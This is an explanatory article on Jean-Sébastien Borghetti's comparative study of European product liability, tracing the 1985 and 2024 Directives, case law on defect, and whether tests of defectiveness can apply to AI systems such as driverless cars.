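# Jean-Sébastien Borghetti's comparative study of product liability and its bearing on harm caused by AI

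## Borghetti's 2004 book and the European law it examines

Product liability is the part of private law that determines who pays when a product injures someone or damages their belongings. Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, a French professor of private law, published a long study of it in 2004, *La Responsabilité du fait des produits. Étude de droit comparé* ("Liability for Products: A Study in Comparative Law"). He has continued to write about the subject, and in recent years he has asked whether rules that lawmakers wrote for factory-made goods can work for artificial intelligence. The question is now practical because a new European directive that expressly covers software applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive keeps the central idea of the 1985 law it replaces, that producers pay for damage caused by defects in their products.

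Borghetti wrote his doctorate at the Sorbonne on product liability. The Paris law publisher LGDJ published his 2004 book, which has 756 pages according to the *Liste des publications de Jean-Sébastien Borghetti* (2023) of Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas. Geneviève Viney wrote the preface, and Borghetti later co-edited a volume of essays in her honour. He has held a chair at Paris-Panthéon-Assas since 2009 and has taken part in European law reform, according to the French Journal of Legal Policy's profile, *Jean-Sébastien Borghetti*.

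From 2018 to 2020 Borghetti sat on the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which had two formations. He belonged to the Product Liability Directive formation, according to a footnote in *Relevance of Risk-benefit for Assessing Defectiveness of a Product*, an article he co-wrote with Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and colleagues. The group's report on AI, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), came from the New Technologies formation, whose list of members does not include him. The Commission had originally wanted guidelines to help courts apply the 1985 law to new technology. Borghetti (2023) recounts in *Taking EU Product Liability Law Seriously* that these were never published, and the Commission decided to rewrite the law instead. He and the Austrian scholar Bernhard Koch then led the team that wrote the European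 Law Institute's *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022), a model text. The institute's council approved it on 5 July 2022, twelve weeks before the Commission published its own proposal. He has continued to write about AI, for instance in *Responsabilité civile et intelligence artificielle* (2025).

### Three grounds for making a producer pay

Suppose the handle of an electric kettle comes off and boiling water burns the woman holding it. Under a rule of fault, she has to show that someone breached a duty to act, or not to act, in a certain way. She might show, for example, that the factory skipped checks that a careful manufacturer carries out. If the factory did those checks and they missed one weak handle, she gets no compensation.

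Strict liability does not require proof of fault. The European version requires a defect in the product, so a woman injured by a kettle has to show that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, however careful the factory was. Under purely causal liability, she would only have to show that the kettle played a part in the accident, so she could recover damages even if the handle was sound and she had simply let go of it.

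Borghetti treats liability for defects as a middle ground between fault liability and purely causal liability. Lawyers often think fault liability is too hard on injured people, and purely causal liability would presumably burden producers too much. He gives the example of an ordinary knife. Nobody wants its maker to pay for every cut finger, so a legislator who chose purely causal liability would have to write a complex set of defences to exclude such cases. Requiring a defect excludes them from the start, though he doubts that it always spares the injured person from proving something very like fault.

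### A claim under the 1985 Directive

The kettle owner would sue under the national statute that implements Council Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive). A directive binds European Union member states to a result, and each state writes it into its own law. Her kettle is a product because the Directive covers electricity and any movable thing, even one built into another thing or into a house.

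Next she needs a defendant. The maker of the finished kettle is a producer, and so are the maker of the handle and the supplier of the raw plastic. A company that only put its name or trade mark on the kettle also counts as a producer. In a 2022 case involving Philips, the EU's Court of Justice held that such a company need not present itself as the producer in any other way. If the kettle came from outside the EU, the importer is liable as well. The shop is liable only if the producer or importer cannot be traced and the shop fails, within a reasonable time, to name the producer or its own supplier.

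Burns from a defective kettle count as damage under the Directive, even if the victim was using it in an office kitchen, because a claim for bodily injury does not depend on being a consumer. Damage to property is covered only if the item is of a type ordinarily intended for private use and its owner used it mainly that way, and a threshold of €500 applies. The Directive therefore provides no compensation for a ruined rug worth €300 or a café's soaked till.

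The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Even then, the producer can raise several defences. The most contested is the development-risk defence, which covers defects that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed at the relevant time.

Her claim may also be too late. She has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Under a separate long-stop period, the producer's liability ends ten years after it put that particular kettle into circulation. If the kettle left the factory in March 2010 and the handle failed in June 2019, the three-year period would run until the summer of 2022, but the long-stop period would end in March 2020, nine months after the accident.

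### How the 1985 Directive came about

European lawyers began to treat product liability as a separate subject in the 1960s, when consumer goods and the accidents they caused were both increasing sharply. Until then, injured people had relied on ordinary contract and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and often had to prove fault. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Germany as Contergan, caused severe birth defects. The disaster strengthened the case for strict liability and showed that one product could injure people in many countries at once.

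The United States had introduced strict product liability first. Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued for it in *Escola v. Coca Cola* in 1944, and the court adopted it in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* in 1963. Two years later the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, applied it to commercial sellers of any product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to its user.

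The European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, published a first draft directive to harmonise national product liability rules in 1976. Agreement took almost nine more years, mainly because some governments did not want to abandon fault-based liability and feared the cost to industry. The dispute came to centre on the development-risk defence, which Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain demanded. The compromise of July 1985 included the defence but let each state opt out of it, so national rules could still differ on the most disputed point. It also let states cap a producer's total liability.

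### Full harmonisation and *Commission v France*

The recitals, the statements of purpose at the head of the Directive, give two kinds of reason for it. Differences between national laws might distort competition and hinder trade, and strict liability would share out the risks of modern technology fairly. These aims are compatible until a country wants to protect injured people better than the Directive does. Allowing this would serve consumer protection, but producers would no longer face the same rules throughout the common market.

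France implemented the Directive only in 1998, about ten years late, and gave claimants better rights than the Directive provided. French law already held professional suppliers strictly liable for unsafe products, and the new statute made it easier to hold suppliers liable than the Directive allowed. The Commission took France to the Court of Justice and won in *Commission v France* (C-52/00), decided in 2002. Santos Silva and colleagues explain that member states may not adopt stricter or more lenient standards within the Directive's scope, apart from a few specific options, which is known as full harmonisation.

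Two features of the Directive support that reading. It lists the points on which states may depart from it, which would have little purpose if they could depart from it anywhere in the claimant's favour. It was also based on Article 100 of the Community's founding treaty, which allowed directives to align national laws that directly affected the common market. The treaty had no provision on consumer protection in 1985. On the supplier rule, the Court added that a supplier who has to pay will bring the producer into the case, leading to extra proceedings that a direct claim against the producer would avoid.

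Borghetti accepts that the ruling is hard to fault on legal technique, but he criticises its effects. France had to rewrite its provisions, and the Barreau de Paris's *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive* (2026) records amending laws in 2004 and 2006. Greece lost a parallel case. The Court barred a more generous strict liability regime in Spain, and Denmark later had to give up strict liability for suppliers as well. Some consumers were left with fewer people to sue, although consumer protection was among the directive's aims.

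Full harmonisation has limits. Injured people can still sue on a different ground, such as fault or a seller's warranty against hidden defects, which is why Dutch courts continue to use their older case law. National judges also interpret the same definition of defect differently.

### What the book argues about this law

Borghetti's 2023 article refers to the book at several points where he questions the foundations of the 1985 Directive. The claim with the widest consequences, on page 194, is that the product liability rules of European countries had already converged strongly before the Directive. If so, little divergence remained to distort competition.

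Borghetti argues that differences between national liability laws do not discriminate between producers, because courts normally apply the law of the place where the injured person lives, where the product was on sale or where the damage happened. A German and an Italian kettle maker who both sell in France are therefore subject to the same French rules. He also doubts that liability costs affect business decisions much, since a lawsuit is an uncertain and distant prospect when a firm launches a product. He cites an American study from the 1980s that put the cost of product liability insurance below 1% of sales, though he concedes that the figure is out of date. His argument is persuasive about discrimination but weaker on the inconvenience of having to learn ten laws to sell in ten countries. A directive with so many national options did not remove that inconvenience either.

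The convergence claim is hard to reconcile with another remark in the same article, that the law across Europe before 1985 looked generally "patchy and unsatisfactory". Both can be true if courts were reaching similar results by different and unreliable routes. A report by the French Assemblée nationale on the 1985 Directive supports this reading. It describes the improvements to national laws as limited, and lists two areas of progress: the creation of a single action for product liability and a definition of defect that simplified the law. On that view, the Directive simplified the law more than it changed the outcome of cases.

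Pages 428 and 429 concern the Directive's validity. Since the Community had no power to legislate on consumer protection in 1985, it arguably had no power to adopt the Directive. The tort scholar Jane Stapleton made a similar argument in 1994. Nobody tested it in court, and later treaties gave the EU the missing power, so the argument no longer puts anyone's claim at risk. It still helps explain *Commission v France*, because the common market was the only aim for which the treaty in force in 1985 gave a legal basis.

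Borghetti also reports that European lawyers knew of the American ideas mostly through German scholars (page 430), so many of those who debated strict liability knew the Californian cases at second hand.

The longest of these passages, pages 587 to 636, sets out the competing justifications for strict product liability and attempts a synthesis. According to the 2023 article's summary, the prevailing justification is that a business should bear the risks it creates. A defective product carries an abnormal risk of damage, and whoever created that risk should pay when the damage occurs. Borghetti finds this "rather convincing", which commits him to the view that a court must be able to say what level of risk is normal for the product in front of it, a judgement that is easier for a kettle handle than for a new medicine.

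### The 2024 Directive and French law

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the 2024 Directive, repeals the 1985 Directive. Its legal basis is again an internal-market provision, Article 114 of the present treaty, and its opening recital (European Union, *Directive (UE) 2024/2853*, 2024) still refers to undistorted competition, so the reform keeps the reasoning that Borghetti attacks. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Responsabilité du fait des produits défectueux* (2024). The 1985 rules still cover older products and have a ten-year long-stop period, so courts could be hearing new claims under them until late 2036.

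Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the 2024 Directive into national law. France's current product liability rules are in articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the Civil Code. A year before the deadline, the deputy Sacha Houlié, in *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*, asked the justice minister when the government would introduce a bill, and whether it would stand alone or form part of the general reform of civil liability that France began in 2017 and has not completed. By March 2026, the Paris bar had reported on a plan for transposition.

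In early December 2026, France still appears not to have finished transposing the 2024 Directive. actuEL Direction juridique reports in *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain* that the government has just tabled a new omnibus bill to adapt French law to EU rules, while the previous one remains unadopted. The new bill has 52 articles on widely varying subjects. Its title mentions consumer affairs, but the report's examples, which include foreign investment and the EU's AI regulation, do not include product liability, so the bill may not transpose the Directive at all. If it is the bill that does so, France will miss the deadline. Late transposition would matter to injured people because a directive does not by itself bind private companies. French judges would have to keep applying the existing articles of the Civil Code, interpreting them as far as possible in line with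 the Directive.

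## What makes a product defective

The owner of the kettle has to prove a defect under either the 1985 or the 2024 Directive. Under Article 6 of the 1985 Directive, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety which a person is entitled to expect". Article 1245-3 of the French Civil Code uses the same definition. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and Article 6 lists three: the product's presentation, the use reasonably expected of it, and the time when the producer put it into circulation. Under the same article, a product is not defective merely because someone later sells a better one.

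Dutch law treats advertising, packaging and the manual as part of a kettle's presentation. It also requires producers to design for people who do not always take precautions. A low price can reduce what buyers may expect, but Santos Silva and colleagues report that in Austria even a cheap bicycle or stepladder must be safe to use.

The standard is objective. A judge decides how much safety the public is entitled to expect, regardless of what the particular buyer expected. A product that breaks a mandatory safety rule is normally defective, but one that complies with every rule can still be defective.

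### The American test behind Article 6

The definition resembles the consumer-expectations test in the official comments to section 402A of the Second Restatement, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. White (2017), in *Directive 85/374/EEC concerning liability for defective products*, names section 402A among the clear influences on the European law.

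By 1985, American courts had largely turned against using the test for design and instruction defects. Santos Silva and colleagues give two reasons for its unpopularity in design cases. It was so open-ended that juries could stretch the idea of a defect beyond reason, and it failed when a danger was obvious. For example, every buyer can see that a kettle's bare metal handle will get hot. Nobody expects it to be safe, so the maker escapes liability even if a plastic sleeve would have cost only a few cents.

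The Third Restatement (1998) adopted a risk-benefit test, which American lawyers call risk-utility, for design defects. Courts compare the extra safety of an alternative design with its cost. For medicines and medical devices, they instead weigh the product's overall benefits against its overall risks, or look only at the warnings.

Borghetti concludes that the 1985 Directive was already out of date when the member states adopted it, at least from an American point of view. That is a little harsh, because Article 6 concerns what people are entitled to expect, not what they actually expect. A European judge can hold that users are entitled to an insulated handle even if they can see that it is missing. The obvious-danger problem is therefore less serious in Europe, but the definition of a defect is just as open-ended.

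Jane Stapleton objected in 1994 that Article 6's definition of a defect is circular. It defines a defect by the safety that people are entitled to expect, but a definition of defect ought to settle what they are entitled to expect. Borghetti accepts the point but doubts that anyone can do much better, since a definition that covers every product and every type of defect has to be open-ended. He thinks a new test would be no clearer, and that lawyers would argue endlessly about how far it differed from the old one. He therefore approved when the Commission kept the substance of the definition in its 2022 proposal.

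This reply works only if one law covers everything from kettles to vaccines. Borghetti himself sees good reasons for separate rules on medicines, such as those Germany has had since 1976. He also regrets that the Commission did not adopt a more precise criterion from the European Law Institute's draft, the safety that a product should provide according to its own design.

### One kettle, three kinds of defect

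Article 6 treats all defects alike, but Borghetti argues that courts have to distinguish between manufacturing, design and instruction defects.

If the drawings call for two rivets in the handle and the injured woman's kettle has only one, the kettle has a manufacturing defect. She can prove this by comparing it with the drawings or with another kettle of the same model. She does not have to explain how the rivet went missing or what checks the factory carried out. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1995 that a manufacturing defect can exist even if the producer had no technical means of detecting it, although a later ruling softened this.

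Suppose instead that every kettle has both rivets, but steam gradually softens the plastic around them. Her kettle matches the drawings, so comparing it with them won't reveal a defect. She has to show that the design should have been different, which usually means pointing to a better one. To use invented figures, say a metal bracket would have prevented the accident and added 40 cents to the cost of each of 500,000 kettles, or €200,000 in all. If the bracket would have prevented 20 burns costing an average of €15,000 each, its benefit is €300,000, and the kettle is defective under a risk-benefit test. At 80 cents each, the brackets would cost €400,000, and the kettle would not be defective under that test. A court could use the same calculation to decide whether the designer was negligent.

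In a third version, the kettle is sound but spits boiling water if filled above a certain level, and the leaflet does not mention this. An injured user then has to show that the producer should have warned of the danger. In a real case of this type, decided by a Polish court in 2015, a patient leaned against the door of a cryogenic treatment chamber, fell out when its magnetic lock gave way, and broke her leg. The court found the design proper, because patients had to be able to leave quickly, but held that the missing warning made the chamber defective.

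Borghetti bases his central criticism on this distinction. Liability for manufacturing defects is truly strict, because the claimant does not have to criticise anyone's conduct. To prove a design or instruction defect, she normally has to show that someone, though not necessarily the producer, failed to take reasonable care. If an outside engineering firm designed the handle carelessly, for example, the company that sells the kettle under its own name would still be liable. Borghetti therefore describes the strictness of the regime as something of a *trompe-l'œil*, and credits Stapleton with a particularly clear demonstration of the point.

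Santos Silva and colleagues describe two decisions that support Borghetti. In 2010 the Spanish Supreme Court held breast implants defective although nobody had established that their oil filling was toxic. It held them defective because the manufacturer had sold them without checking the filling, which is a criticism of the manufacturer's conduct. In the Netherlands, the test for fault has moved closer to the test for defect. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that it is wrongful to market a product that causes damage in normal use, and Dutch courts now apply the same criterion under the Directive and under ordinary fault law.

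### Avoidability in the English courts

English judges have disagreed about whether a court may consider that the producer could not have avoided the harm. If it may, the test for a defect becomes more like a test for fault.

In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions sued successfully under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the British statute that implements the 1985 Directive. Mr Justice Burton distinguished standard from non-standard products instead of using the usual three categories. Infected blood was non-standard, so he compared its safety with that of other blood. He held that it was irrelevant whether the producers could have avoided the risk, because the Directive was meant to free consumers from having to prove negligence.

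In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip, Mr Justice Hickinbottom rejected Burton's rewording of the test as one of "legitimate expectation" and favoured a flexible assessment of all the relevant circumstances. Mrs Justice Andrews followed him in *Gee v DePuy* (2018), another case about hips, and held that avoidability, cost and the balance of risks and benefits could all be relevant. She reasoned that a court cannot always decide how much risk the public should tolerate without considering the product's benefits. The Court of Appeal cited *Wilkes* with approval in 2019, so the flexible approach now has stronger support than Burton's.

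The results are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. An infected bag of blood differs from other bags, like a product with a manufacturing defect, so a court can call it defective without discussing alternatives. The hip cases were about designs, which a judge can hardly assess without considering alternatives. Andrews refused to divide defects into manufacturing, design and warning defects, but that division, which Borghetti uses, explains the difference between the cases better than the judges' competing readings of Article 6.

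*Gee* also shows that defect and fault are not quite the same, even for designs. Andrews held that a court assessing a product's safety at the time of sale may use everything that has come to light since, even if nobody knew it then. A careful designer could therefore have produced a defective hip. The producer's remaining protection is the development-risk defence, which the producer has to prove. In a fault claim, the claimant would normally have to show that the designer should have known of the risk.

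### French rulings on medicines and vaccines

A medicine can harm a patient while working as intended, and a safer version may not exist. French lawyers generally have little sympathy for economic analysis of law, but they often discuss the risk-benefit test for medicines. Several appeal courts used it in litigation over the hepatitis B vaccine and held that the vaccine was not defective, even if it sometimes caused nervous system diseases, because its benefits to the community greatly outweighed that risk.

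The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned two such judgments in 2012 and 2013. It held that a good balance of risks and benefits could not by itself rule out a defect, though it did not forbid the test. The lower courts should also have considered the facts from which judges had presumed that the vaccine caused the illness, such as the short time between injection and first symptoms and the lack of any family history. These facts might also justify presuming that the doses were defective.

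A 2018 case concerned a young woman who died of a pulmonary embolism that her family attributed to her contraceptive pill. The appeal court had dismissed the claim against the producer because the leaflet mentioned the risk. The Cour de cassation overturned that ruling, holding that the appeal judges should have asked whether the seriousness and frequency of the embolisms outweighed the pill's expected benefits.

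Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas lists a commentary by Borghetti on each of these three rulings, including one from 2012 whose title asks what a defective vaccine is. Santos Silva and colleagues read the cases together as a two-stage inquiry, in which a court first weighs risks and benefits and, if the balance is favourable, then considers the facts of the individual case. They consider the second stage vague and unjustified, at least where the claimant attacks the medicine's design. They seem right, because the timing of symptoms may be evidence that a vaccine caused an illness, but it isn't evidence that the vaccine is less safe than it should be. A court that infers a defect from such facts comes close to imposing liability for causation alone.

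They also prefer to weigh a product's risks and benefits across all users. If a court considered only the claimant, any medicine would be defective for the rare patient who suffers a serious side effect, so the same pill would be defective in some cases but not others.

### *Boston Scientific* and the abnormal risk of failure

Most French authors take Article 6 of the 1985 Directive to mean that a product is defective if it is abnormally dangerous. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this reading in *Boston Scientific* (2015). White counted nine preliminary rulings directly concerning the Directive by 2017, but Borghetti wrote in 2023 that *Boston Scientific* was the only one that dealt directly with the meaning of defect.

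The case began when German health insurers sought to recover the cost of replacing pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The devices belonged to groups with an increased risk of failure. The Court held that if the products in a group or production series have a potential defect, a judge may treat each of them as defective without proof that the individual product has the fault. Surgery to replace such a device also counts as damage if it is necessary to overcome the defect.

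Patients with such implants have less to prove than they would under the ordinary rule on manufacturing defects. The kettle owner has to show that her own handle lacked a rivet, whereas the patient only has to show that the device came from a suspect group. The Court relied on how much patients depend on these devices, and it is uncertain whether the same rule would cover a batch of suspect kettles. The expert group on which Borghetti sat discussed how far the idea of a potential defect could apply to other products.

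Bergkamp (2015), in *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?*, complained that the Court had generalised and avoided the difficult issues in the German court's questions. Bergkamp, who worked at a commercial law firm in Brussels, also expected the ruling to raise insurance premiums. The complaint is partly fair, because the Court did not say how far above normal a risk must be to count as abnormal. National courts have not always followed the Court's approach. In 2017 a Polish court declined to hold a defibrillator defective although it repeatedly gave inadequate shocks, finding that the likely cause was damage from the device's "standard operation". Santos Silva and colleagues call that judgment highly controversial.

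### Risk-benefit in thirteen legal systems

Neither the Directive nor *Boston Scientific* settles whether courts may use a risk-benefit test. To find out what courts do in practice, Borghetti and ten co-authors compared thirteen European legal systems in their 2021 study. For each country, they described the statutory definition, the leading cases and the views of legal scholars. This method can reveal differences in reasoning, but it cannot measure how often courts reason in a particular way. Some countries also had few judgments to examine.

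Santos Silva and colleagues found that only German law formally distinguishes between manufacturing, design and instruction defects. Scholars everywhere use the distinction, however, and courts tend to apply consumer expectations to manufacturing defects and to add other tests, including risk-benefit, for design and instruction defects. Courts almost always refer to risk-benefit implicitly, except in England and in French cases about medicines.

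National courts often reach similar considerations under other names:

- Germany's Federal Court of Justice supports the test in principle for design defects. A design is defective if an alternative would have brought a gain in safety that outweighs its extra manufacturing cost.
- Danish, Norwegian and Swedish lawyers speak of "system errors". A producer is not liable for a risk that is unavoidable, generally known and generally accepted. On this basis the Norwegian Supreme Court rejected the claim of a dentist who had developed an allergy to a filling material.
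- Austrian scholars mostly reject the test or ignore it. Even so, their Supreme Court has held that where a risk is unavoidable, judges should consider the product's benefits in deciding whether it belongs on the market at all.

The study sets out arguments for and against using risk-benefit reasoning to decide whether a product is defective. Such reasoning resembles negligence, which the Directive was supposed to leave behind, and it in effect gives producers a defence that is not on the Directive's closed list. But a design is hard to judge without it, and regulators already weigh risks and benefits before they approve a medicine.

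The most serious objection appears in the study's section on Italy. Producers can predict statistically how many people a medicine will injure, just as they can predict how many faulty items will leave a factory, and they can cover both through insurance or higher prices. If this justifies strict liability when a bottle explodes, it is hard to see why a patient with a rare side effect should bear the loss alone. According to the section on France, however, a risk-benefit test is enough for judging a medicine's design. If the purpose of strict liability is to spread predictable losses, the Italian argument is stronger, but if producers should pay only for abnormal risks, as Borghetti believes, courts need a way to decide which risks are normal.

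Borghetti's comparative study concludes that only the Court of Justice can give a binding answer on what makes a product defective, and that national courts should not be left to develop their own. Under full harmonisation, a French and an Austrian claimant should face the same standard, but at present they may not.

### Nolan's challenge and the middle ground

If much of strict product liability is fault under another name, legislators might consider abolishing it. The English tort scholar Donal Nolan argues for this in *Against Strict Product Liability*. Borghetti says repeal is a less extravagant idea than it seems, and that its advocates in Britain have argued for it forcefully on grounds other than the small number of claims. He cites Nolan in particular on the difficulty of separating products from services. The regime depends on that distinction, which has never been entirely clear,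 and extending the regime to software blurs it further and calls the regime's justification into question. If a badly made thermostat burns someone, its maker is strictly liable, but if a repairer fits a good thermostat badly and it causes the same burn, the victim will often have to prove fault.

On Borghetti's account of defect, repealing strict liability would change little for many victims of bad designs, who already have to prove something close to fault. A woman injured because her kettle lacked a rivet would lose a great deal, because she would have to investigate the factory's procedures. That is a reason to keep strict liability for manufacturing defects, but it does not show that a single test should govern every kind of defect.

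Borghetti defends the middle ground mainly by rejecting the alternatives, including purely causal liability. New Zealand has compensated accident victims without regard to fault under a statute passed in 1972, but the EU has no power to impose such a scheme on its member states. Some consumer groups and associations of people injured by medicines want courts to presume a defect whenever a product causes damage, leaving the producer to disprove it. Borghetti thinks this may suit certain products but is too radical as a general rule. He would therefore keep defect as the basis of liability and normally require the claimant to prove it, though he accepts that the concept is costly to administer.

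A claimant who can prove a design or instruction defect can often prove fault as well. Her choice between the Directive and ordinary national law then depends on which has more favourable rules on matters such as defences and recoverable losses. Until 2002, for example, German law allowed compensation for non-financial harm under the ordinary fault rules but not under the statute that implemented the Directive.

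## Whether an AI system can be called defective

To win a claim over a badly designed kettle, an injured person has to show how the maker should have designed it. Someone run over by a driverless car has to show the same about software that learned much of its behaviour from recorded journeys. Borghetti has written about such accidents since 2017, when he published *L'accident généré par l'intelligence artificielle autonome* ("Accidents Caused by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence"). His staff page at Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas lists two English texts from 2019, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence: What Should its Basis Be?* and *How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?*, and a 2023 chapter, *Adapting Product Liability to Digitalization: Trying Not to Put New Wine Into Old Wineskins*.

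Irina Carnat's *The Notion of Defectiveness Applied to Autonomous Vehicles* draws repeatedly on Borghetti's *How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?* Carnat applies the European and American tests of defect to driverless cars and finds neither convincing. This leads her to question, citing Borghetti, whether defect is a suitable concept for AI at all.

### Why a harmful decision rarely looks like a manufacturing defect

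Comparing a kettle with another of the same model can reveal a missing rivet. But cars of the same model usually run the same software, so if one brakes too late for a cyclist at dusk, another would probably have done the same. A car can still have a manufacturing defect in the ordinary sense, such as a cracked sensor. Carnat expects these defects to be mostly in the hardware and to cause little legal difficulty.

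Conventional software can also depart from its specification. If a programmer enters a braking distance in feet instead of metres, an expert can point to the line and say what it should have been. A machine-learning system rarely has such a line. Its developers choose the training data, the objective and the tests, but nobody writes down when the car should brake for a particular cyclist. A court could treat "do not hit cyclists" as the specification, but then every collision with a cyclist would depart from it, and the maker would be liable merely because its car caused the harm.

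In *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation* (2022), Koch, Borghetti and colleagues add a category of their own, "interconnectivity defects". These arise when a system draws on outside data or interacts with another system and the combination causes harm, so the fault may not lie in any single product. For most other harmful decisions, the claimant has to challenge the system's design, and she needs something to compare it with.

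### Three fleets and four tests of defect

In an example with invented figures, three fleets each drive 100 million kilometres a year on the same roads. The human-driven fleet has 100 injury crashes, and careful drivers would have avoided 60 of them. Automated fleet A has 40 crashes and automated fleet B has 20. A careful human would have avoided 10 of A's crashes and 6 of B's. Because the two systems make different mistakes, B's software would have avoided 28 of A's crashes, and A's software would have avoided 8 of B's. Each crash injures one person, and a decision by the software causes each crash in the automated fleets.

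| Test | Fleet A: victims compensated out of 40 | Fleet B: victims compensated out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A careful human in the same situation | 10 | 6 |
| The other system in the same situation | 28 | 8 |
| Overall crash rate, against human drivers | 0 | 0 |
| Overall crash rate, against the safest system | 40 | 0 |
| No test of defect, only involvement in the crash | 40 | 20 |

Carnat cites Borghetti for the view that the careful-human test is pointless, although its appeal is obvious. Sixteen people are hurt who would have been safe with a good driver, and the 60 victims of careless humans can claim for just that reason. Carnat takes her explanation of why the test is pointless from *Robot Liability*, a chapter by the German scholar Gerhard Wagner: the crashes that a machine causes differ from those that a reasonable driver cannot avoid. Software does not get drunk or tired, but it may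 mistake steam for a wall. A test based only on such mistakes ignores all the crashes that the software prevented. It also shows too little about the design, since a human's ability to avoid one crash does not mean that better software could have avoided it without causing others.

On Carnat's account, Borghetti thinks it is a mistake to compare two automated systems in the situation that led to the crash, because what counts is each algorithm's overall results. The comparison looks fairer because both are machines, but he likens it to the way courts look for negligence. The figures support his view. Fleet B has half as many crashes as fleet A, yet its maker would pay for the 8 that A's software would have avoided. With ten manufacturers instead of two, one of them would nearly always have avoided any given crash, so almost everyone would receive compensation under this test.

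Wagner therefore wants courts to judge the whole system, meaning every car that runs the same software. If courts compare the automated fleets with human drivers, neither fleet is defective and none of their victims receives compensation. If they compare them with the safest system, only fleet A is defective. Wagner objects to this comparison too, because only the safest algorithm on the market would escape liability. His objection has less force under the 2024 Directive, which provides that a product is not defective merely because a better one is already on the market or arrives later. Fleet B's record can show what is achievable, but a court would need some further reason to hold fleet A defective.

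The 40 in the table is also a high estimate, because it holds only if a court would attribute all of A's crashes to the defect. If each victim had to prove that safer software would have prevented her crash, 28 would succeed.

### How many crashes are acceptable

A court that looks at overall results has to decide how many crashes are too many. Buiten (2023) accepts in *Product Liability for Defective AI* that courts need to determine an acceptable failure rate, and also how far users must monitor the system. Article 6 of the 1985 Directive does not set such a rate, but the finding of a defect depends on it. If the limit in the example is 30 crashes per 100 million kilometres, fleet A is defective and fleet B is not. If the limit is 50, neither is defective, and if it is 15, both are.

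The number may also be hard to apply. A new fleet that has driven only 5 million kilometres would be expected to have one crash at B's rate and five at the human rate. If it has had three, nobody can say with confidence which rate is closer to the fleet's true rate. Whatever the limit, a victim's claim depends on the fleet's record and hardly at all on what happened to her. A person hit by a B car in broad daylight gets nothing, while a person hit by an A car may recover in full even if no driver could have avoided the crash.

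Buiten proposes a risk-utility test based on the design of the AI, with different standards for different types of defect. Carnat points out that someone can almost always describe a safer alternative after a crash, so applying such a test rigidly would make the manufacturer liable nearly every time. Engineers could, for instance, retrain the software on the scene it misread. They would then have to show that the retrained version does not cause new crashes elsewhere, which again means measuring overall results.

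Carnat also cites Borghetti, who objects to weighing a system's risks directly against its benefits because the two differ in nature. The objection is less persuasive for cars than for many other products, because the main benefit of a safer car is fewer injuries and the main risk is more injuries. It is stronger if the benefits include an hour's sleep on the way to work or independence for a blind passenger.

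Carnat would rely on harmonised technical standards and testing before sale rather than leave the decision to individual judges. Koch and colleagues also expect precise technical requirements to help claimants. They observe that everyone knows a lawnmower should not cut off its user's toes, but that it is less obvious what to expect of an algorithm. A regulator with data on every fleet is better placed to set a crash limit than a judge with one case, though complying with that limit would not settle a claim.

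### Software, learning and updates in the 2024 Directive

The 2024 Directive makes clear that AI is a product, because its definition of a product includes software, whether the user installs it or reaches it over the internet. The developer counts as a manufacturer. The Directive excludes free and open-source software unless it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The European Law Institute had recommended much the same in its model text, whose drafting Borghetti co-led. The drafting team considered naming AI separately but decided this would add nothing, because digital content already included it.

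The 2024 Directive changes the definition of defect only modestly, although Wagner (2022), in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, considers that the Commission's revision breaks new ground. The Directive keeps the old test and adds the safety that the law requires. It also lengthens the list of circumstances for courts to consider, which now includes the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale.

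A recital adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The Institute's model text went further, and according to its commentary, a product "must be considered defective" if its design allowed it to acquire dangerous properties later. That removes the need for a benchmark if a car learns on the road to cut corners and then hits someone. It does little for the victim if the developer trained the system before release and the software has not changed since. She still needs to compare the system with the careful human, the rival system or the crash rate, and the Directive does not specify which.

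If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after selling it, for example by sending updates, a court now assesses the product's safety as of the date that control ends. If fleet A's maker sends out an update in the third year that makes the cars brake later, the cars can become defective then, although they were safe when they left the factory. The maker may also be liable for failing to provide an update that the cars needed to stay safe. But an update that cuts A's crashes from 40 to 30 does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, because the rule on better products also covers updates.

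In the European Law Institute's *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023), Borghetti and his colleagues called the Commission's definition of defect correct and "a step forward". They also wanted it to refer to the product's own design, which would have simplified claims over a missing rivet or a mistyped distance, but not over a trained system's bad decision.

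### *Krone* and harmful information

An AI system can also injure people by telling them something false. The leading case on false information is *Krone* (C-65/20), which the Court of Justice decided in 2021. An Austrian newspaper's health column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader kept it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the paper was only its medium.

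The recitals of the 2024 Directive likewise explain that information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of an e-book or a media file. Koch and colleagues would also exclude map data for navigation systems. But a car that follows a wrong map into a river might still be defective if it should have detected the water.

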